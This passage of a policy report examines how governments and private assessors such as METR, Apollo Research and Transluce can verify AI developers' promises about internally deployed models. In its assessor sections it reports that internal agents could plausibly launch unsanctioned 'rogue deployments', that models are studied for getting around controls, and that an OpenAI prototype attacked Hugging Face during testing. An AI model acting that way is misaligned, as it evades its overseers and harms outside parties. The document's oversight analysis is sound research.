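1. **Find the promise in the right document.** Check whether it appears in the framework that the company published to comply with the law, and use the version in force at the time.
2. **Confirm that a reporting duty applied.** Check the law's start date, whether it covers the company, where staff used the model, and whether the duty depends on a release.
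3. **Find out who has the report.** If it is confidential, the public can establish that the company had to file it, but usually not that the company did so or what the report contained.
4. **Match the model and the dates.** Compare the version and period in the report with the snapshot that staff used and the day they began using it.
5. **Separate claims from records.** A dated test result or approval is stronger evidence than a summary that mentions one.
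6. **Look for an independent source.** A government test, an employee's account or documents from an investigation may confirm or contradict the company.

The table applies this to the six kinds of commitment. It assumes that the company files everything the laws require and that officials can read those filings. The public would usually learn less than officials would.

| Commitment | What a report could tell officials | What would still be missing |
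|---|---|---|
| Testing before or during internal use | That the company assessed catastrophic risks, and what it concluded | The full results, and proof that the tests came before the first use |
| Safeguards and monitoring | How the company says it stops models from getting around oversight, and some failures | Logs showing that the safeguards were running and covered all internal use |
| Protection of weights | The company's stated security procedures, and some serious breaches | A security audit, since a lack of reported breaches does not prove that the controls work |
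| Duties once AI automates research | For a model on the EU market, how the company used it to build or check others | Records of the research itself, and similar detail for internal-only models |
| Internal sign-off | The procedure for reviewing risks before extensive internal use | A dated approval for the particular model |
| Pausing work or notifying a government | That the company notified the government, because officials have the report | Training logs showing a pause, and any incident or model the company left out |

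Reports are most useful for a promise to notify a government. For the other commitments, they mainly tell officials what to ask for next.

Legally required reports are of limited use to the public in checking whether OpenAI kept its promise to test significant internal agents before deployment. SB 53 required OpenAI to explain how it assesses risks from internal use and to send California summaries of its assessments. One of those summaries may have covered the Hugging Face prototype, but the public cannot read it. Even an official who could read it would need dates, which it may not include, to tell whether testing came before use. The public evidence shows that OpenAI had a legal duty to report on internal risks, but not that any government had confirmed that OpenAI tested the prototype before using it.

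## Getting outsiders access to internal models: private assessors and proposals for governments

In 2026, private organisations had more access to frontier developers' internal models than the published terms of any government testing arrangement require. They read internal records, questioned staff and worked with models that had no release date. The developers allowed this voluntarily and set many of the conditions, which limits what the findings can establish. Several proposals would instead give officials a legal right to information about internal models, or to the models themselves.

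### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly resistant to security measures and monitoring.

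METR assessed whole companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, so it did not need a planned release to trigger it. This kind of assessment can reach a model in its first days of wide use, provided the company submits that model. For example, wide use of Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic began eight days into METR's assessment window.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public details METR could publish. Before approving any details, a company could also leave the pilot silently for any reason, so readers cannot rule out that a fifth company joined and withdrew.

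METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is better evidence about risk across the industry than about whether any one company kept a particular promise.

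David Rein of METR came closer to checking a promise when he spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such tests can show whether a company's monitors work as well as it claims. To find out whether the monitors cover all internal use, Rein would also have needed a full list of internal models and the logs for each.

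### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It agreed with the February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed without it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

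METR also drew on non-public evidence from an earlier review, including a version of the report it was then reviewing with five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about it. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted text and METR assessed the redactions. A reviewer with this access can tell the public whether a company has hidden evidence that would change the conclusion.

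These reviews are most useful for checking Anthropic's commitments on automated research, because those commitments depend on whether its models have crossed a threshold. But the reviews assess the company's argument rather than inspect its practices, so METR could find the argument sound without learning whether a particular monitor was running in June or who approved a model before staff used it.

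METR had more to draw on when it reviewed the August report, because it was also investigating the pace of research at Anthropic. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. For the wider investigation, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

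### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access to a company's staff, systems or documents is similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this kind of access to a team that would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models.

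Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can require limited redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

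In theory, this arrangement could let outsiders check more kinds of commitments than any other described here. A team with employee-like access could look for a dated approval of an internal model, compare it with the first day of use, and read the monitoring logs for the days between. It could also ask researchers whether a promised pause happened. Checking how well the company protects its model weights would probably require a separate security audit.

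However, the team may not spend its time this way. METR's published work mostly assesses risk, and the amount of risk a company creates doesn't reliably show whether it has kept its promises. METR's findings would be evidence that Anthropic kept a commitment only if METR stated that it had examined that commitment.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to the industry and entirely dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

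Anthropic responds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. These terms reasonably address the worry about money, but not the assessors' need for the company's permission, which is the more serious problem for verification. Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but a bank cannot dismiss a supervisor whose findings it dislikes.

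Anthropic's choices in September show how freely a developer can choose its assessors. That month, Amodei promised METR this access, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) introduced four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of most of the work, and two of the assessors published their own terms.

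| Assessor | What it will examine | Commitments it could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to get around controls in training, tests and internal use | Testing; safeguards and monitoring |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a further test of its monitors | Safeguards and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Testing |
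| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Monitoring of training; its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these four tasks focuses on protecting weights, internal sign-off, or OpenAI's promises to halt development. An assessor could come across evidence about these topics, but good results on all four tasks would not show that OpenAI had kept those promises.

Apollo's work comes closest to examining everyday internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will look at what happened inside the company to learn, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal deployment. A government tester with only a copy of the model could not answer that question.

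Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had used a new agent before its safety tests were finished, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as dated records, to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would have the right to disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

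The terms for internal-only models are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, but the agreement bars it from publishing results related to internal-only models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not provide for sharing the findings with a government.

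OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff before the pilot and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Critics point out that this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

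OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce likewise describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

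### Why private access is not government verification

Embedded assessors can examine what tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, and that many depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face breach supports the argument because the clearest warnings were inside OpenAI.

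However, a government cannot simply adopt the findings as its own, as a dispute in the UK showed. On 27 November 2026, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic's research. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

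Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that those reasons did not prevent it from showing the report to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

METR, a private nonprofit, has seen evidence about Anthropic's internal research that a parliamentary committee has so far been unable to get. METR could not simply give the committee this evidence, because it received it on Anthropic's terms. The committee can read METR's conclusions and decide how far to trust them, but it cannot check them against the evidence.

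Private assessors also have no power to enforce their findings. If METR found that Anthropic had skipped a promised review, it could object and, subject to redactions, publish, but it could not fine the company or order it to stop using the model. A company also decides who assesses it, what they examine and whether they can return, so a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

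Companies have also sometimes voluntarily given governments more than a finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, which helped government testers find weaknesses that the companies then fixed. But the testing covered only the safeguards the companies chose to share.

Anyone citing a private assessment should name the assessor and the exact question it studied. The evidence supports saying that "METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research," but not that "independent experts have verified Anthropic's internal safeguards." Nor does a private assessment show that a government checked anything.

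### What the proposals would give a government

Proposals for closing this gap range from written answers to permanent inspection. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose a fixed list of facts about internal models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines regular reports with government examiners. Stix and colleagues propose outside oversight of internal deployment. Brinton would bar developers from using unreleased models for their research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

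| Proposal | Trigger | What a government would get | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues: set disclosures | A significant change in internal use, or 90 days, whichever comes first | Written answers | The company understates a risk or decides that a change is not significant |
| ARI: reports on automated research | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change | Figures on how much research AI does and how much of it people review | The company is slow to recognise a change as material |
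| ARI: government examinations | Scheduled reviews, incidents and whistleblower reports | Tests of models and inspection of company practices | The government has too few qualified examiners |
| Stix and colleagues: outside oversight | Internal deployment | Whatever the overseers pass on | The company controls the overseers or what they see |
| Brinton: research only with released models | Release | No special access, but the same model the public can test | The company describes research as testing, or releases a model too early |
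| Amodei: a waiting period | The end of training | Time for a test before the model works on its successors | The law provides the time but no right to test |

Charnock and colleagues' list has 15 questions about what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them. If a company finds that too much, they suggest starting with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
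- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

They prefer regular standalone reports to a section in a system card. System cards accompany releases, so ongoing research with an internal model could go unreported. A company would publish a general summary and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors.

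The list leaves out information that matters for checking companies' promises. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running, but gave those questions lower priority. Without knowing how long a model has been in use, a regulator could learn which safeguards protect it but not whether the company tested it before staff began using it. Adding the date of first use to each report would fix this with little extra work.

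Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a written record against them. That seems right for plain falsehoods, but less so for accurate, uninformative statements, such as Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

ARI's plan goes much further. It would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computation) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its definition of "deployment" would expressly include internal use, unlike the one in California's SB 53.

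Under ARI's plan, one group of officials would test models, and another would examine each company's safety practices, as the US Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch what the other misses. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can find that the company never ran a test it had promised. The examiners would check separately whether a company follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. The first check would cover whether the company kept a particular promise.

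The proposed reports on automated research are modeled on US securities law, which requires public companies to report every quarter and to disclose major events quickly. Developers would report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI research and the share of AI output that people examine. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for missing records.

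A four-day reporting deadline could have made a difference for Mythos Preview. If ARI's rules had applied, and Anthropic had recognised on 24 February, when wide internal use began, that the model materially changed how much of its research AI could do, the report would have been due on 2 March. That is 36 days before partners got the model and six days before a 30-day testing window would have opened. But the deadline would run only from when the company discovered a material change. ARI leaves the details to later rules, which would need to tie the deadline to a number or a concrete event to stop companies from waiting.

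Charnock and colleagues list the proposal from Stix and colleagues, published through Apollo Research, among those for regular reporting and for outside evaluations or oversight bodies. An oversight body could review a model before staff use it, which would help check promises about testing and sign-off. Its value to a government would depend on who appoints the members, whether they can see original records, and whether they must report a disagreement to officials.

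Brinton's simpler rule would remove the research advantage of internal models. A government would not need early access, because it could test the same model that the company's researchers were using. Outsiders can also see whether a company has released a model, so the rule's trigger is clear.

Brinton's rule would have required Anthropic to either stop using Mythos Preview for research or put it on sale, even though Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. A company in a close race might choose to sell. The rule would also need an exception for testing, but the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. An inspector would still need logs to find out whether staff were using an unreleased model for research under another name.

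A waiting period would address late access more directly. If a developer could not use a new model for AI research for 60 days after training it, a government could in principle test the model before the developer used it to build the next one. The law would also have to grant the government access to the model, and would have to cover the snapshots that staff use before training ends.

According to ARI, Congress is weighing many measures, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published plans for federal legislation. White adds that Amodei's latest principles for a law include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The first thing to check in judging whether a bill covers internal models is its definition of "deploy". If the definition requires a model to leave the company, most duties will begin too late to cover internal use. The next things to check are whether the bill grants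 power to inspect records without the company's consent and to act on a model that has no release date.

ARI's plan has all three. In an emergency, the government could order a company to stop using a model internally, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court. The plan would also leave state duties in place unless a federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so California would keep receiving its summaries of internal risk until federal reports provided something equivalent. But the plan is only a blueprint, and ARI notes that its view of any bill will depend on the exact wording.

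### Leaks, theft and trade secrets

The most obvious objection to giving outsiders access is that it creates more opportunities for theft. An attacker who could not break into a developer's systems might break into a regulator's, and a detailed account of a company's monitors would help anyone trying to avoid them.

Charnock and colleagues reply that not all information is equally risky. Describing how a company trains its models to behave well usually reveals no specific weakness, but details of its monitors and filters might. They would limit public reports to general descriptions and send the sensitive parts to regulators through the secure channels that auditors in other industries already use.

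Having outsiders examine evidence at the company is probably safer than sending it to them. METR's team at Anthropic works with company equipment, and OpenAI provides on-site devices for Transluce. Government examiners could also use company equipment, so the model weights would never have to leave the developer's systems. This would give more people inside access, and they would need vetting. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, but a company should not be able to choose its government inspectors, so the government would have to vet them.

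Trade secrets raise a different problem, since even an honest and careful reader could learn something useful to a competitor. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals might race to match it.

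These are good reasons to keep some information from the public and competitors, but much weaker ones for keeping it from officials legally bound to secrecy, the distinction Byrne drew. ARI proposes exempting trade secrets in the reports from freedom of information requests and restricting examiners' moves to and from the companies they examine. Because secrecy would require the public to trust the regulator, ARI also proposes publishing summaries on safety and human oversight, along with a combined annual report on the industry.

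### The burden on research

Developers could reasonably object that their best safety researchers would spend their time answering questions. METR says staff at the four companies in its pilot put in substantial effort, and the pilot was voluntary and run by a friendly assessor. If every significant change required a report, fast-moving teams might also rush the reports or fill them in badly.

Charnock and colleagues have not measured the costs. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up its reporting. Later reports could reuse system cards, test results and the summaries that California already requires. They add, citing Delaney and colleagues, that a company could mostly reaffirm its earlier safety case if little had changed, and write a full report only after a large jump in ability or risk.

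The initial list would be worth having even without a regulator, because a company that can't list its internal models can't reliably keep promises about them. When OpenAI shut down the prototype's family of models after the Hugging Face breach, its staff at first missed one.

Reports could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since anything they find might count against them. ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and that companies that correct their own errors in good faith should have protection. Disclosures could still embarrass companies, but keeping the reports confidential would limit this. ARI also limits its plan to a handful of well-funded developers, so small companies and universities would have no new duties.

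### Misuse of early access by governments

Early access to internal models would give officials powerful tools as well as information. An agency that learns from a test that a model can break into foreign networks may want to use it to do so. The NSA, for example, judges models under Executive Order 14409 but also has its own reasons to use them. Officials could also use their access to pressure a company for unrelated reasons. ARI accuses the current administration of regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

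ARI's plan deals with the second danger better than the first. It limits emergency powers to senior officials in named offices, requires substantial evidence of severe harm and gives courts the final decision. It has no comparable rule to stop a security agency from using an internal model for its own operations.

A law could reduce that danger by giving access to an agency with no operational use for the models, allowing tests only on the developer's premises, and logging every request that examiners send to a model. Most checks on a company's conduct do not require officials to use the model. An examiner can read a dated approval or a monitoring log without being able to use the model for hacking. Access to records is therefore harder to misuse in this way than access to models, and it is also more useful for checking several kinds of commitment.

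Internal models could still be misused if governments had no access to them. Charnock and colleagues note that a few people inside a company could misuse a powerful internal model without anyone outside knowing. Among other disclosures, they propose that companies report roughly how many employees have access and how senior those employees are.

### Finding enough qualified staff

Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies compete to hire them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Inspectors without enough expertise could miss problems and give companies a clean result.

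The private assessments suggest how many examiners a government would need. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. Placing six examiners in each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take 30 people. A national institute could realistically employ that many, since UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. But 30 is probably a minimum, because neither six-person team covers every kind of commitment, and experts in biological weapons are unlikely to be experts in computer security.

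ARI would give the government dedicated funding and hiring powers, perhaps through the special pay rules of a national laboratory. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Private organisations could join once officials had certified that enough of them were qualified. Developers would pay these organisations through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of an organisation's income that could come from any one developer. In the last phase, each developer would choose one examiner for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, so that the developer could not rely only on an examiner it liked.

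ARI's plan would use the skills of groups such as METR without leaving the final decision to them. But ARI acknowledges that a strong market of independent examiners may never develop, so the plan would permanently keep some government examiners in every area.

### Deciding when internal use begins

A rule triggered by internal deployment must define when deployment begins, because companies usually introduce a new model in stages. A few researchers may try an early snapshot, then a larger team may use it to write code, and only later do most employees get access. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the date when most employees had access to a model. Charnock and colleagues' definition would start with the first privileged task, such as AI research or the evaluation of another model. OpenAI's new monitoring rule applies even earlier, during reinforcement learning in which a sufficiently capable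 model uses tools.

The choice would have mattered a lot for the Hugging Face prototype. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, so a rule that applies once most employees have access might never have applied. A rule based on privileged tasks would have applied once staff used the prototype for research. A rule like OpenAI's could have applied while the prototype was being trained, before the evaluations that led to the attack.

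Charnock and colleagues try to avoid the problem by requiring reports after material changes in risk and whenever staff give internal models a new kind of privileged task. This works well for a model that keeps changing, because it has no single start date. The company still decides which changes are material, although a new kind of task is easier to recognise than a change in risk.

A law could require a company to record three dates rather than one: when a model first used tools in training, when it first did a privileged task, and when it first became available to most staff. The earliest date could trigger a short notice to the regulator, and the later ones could trigger fuller reports or an examination. An inspector checking a promise to test a model "before internal use" could then compare the test date with all three and ask which one the company meant.
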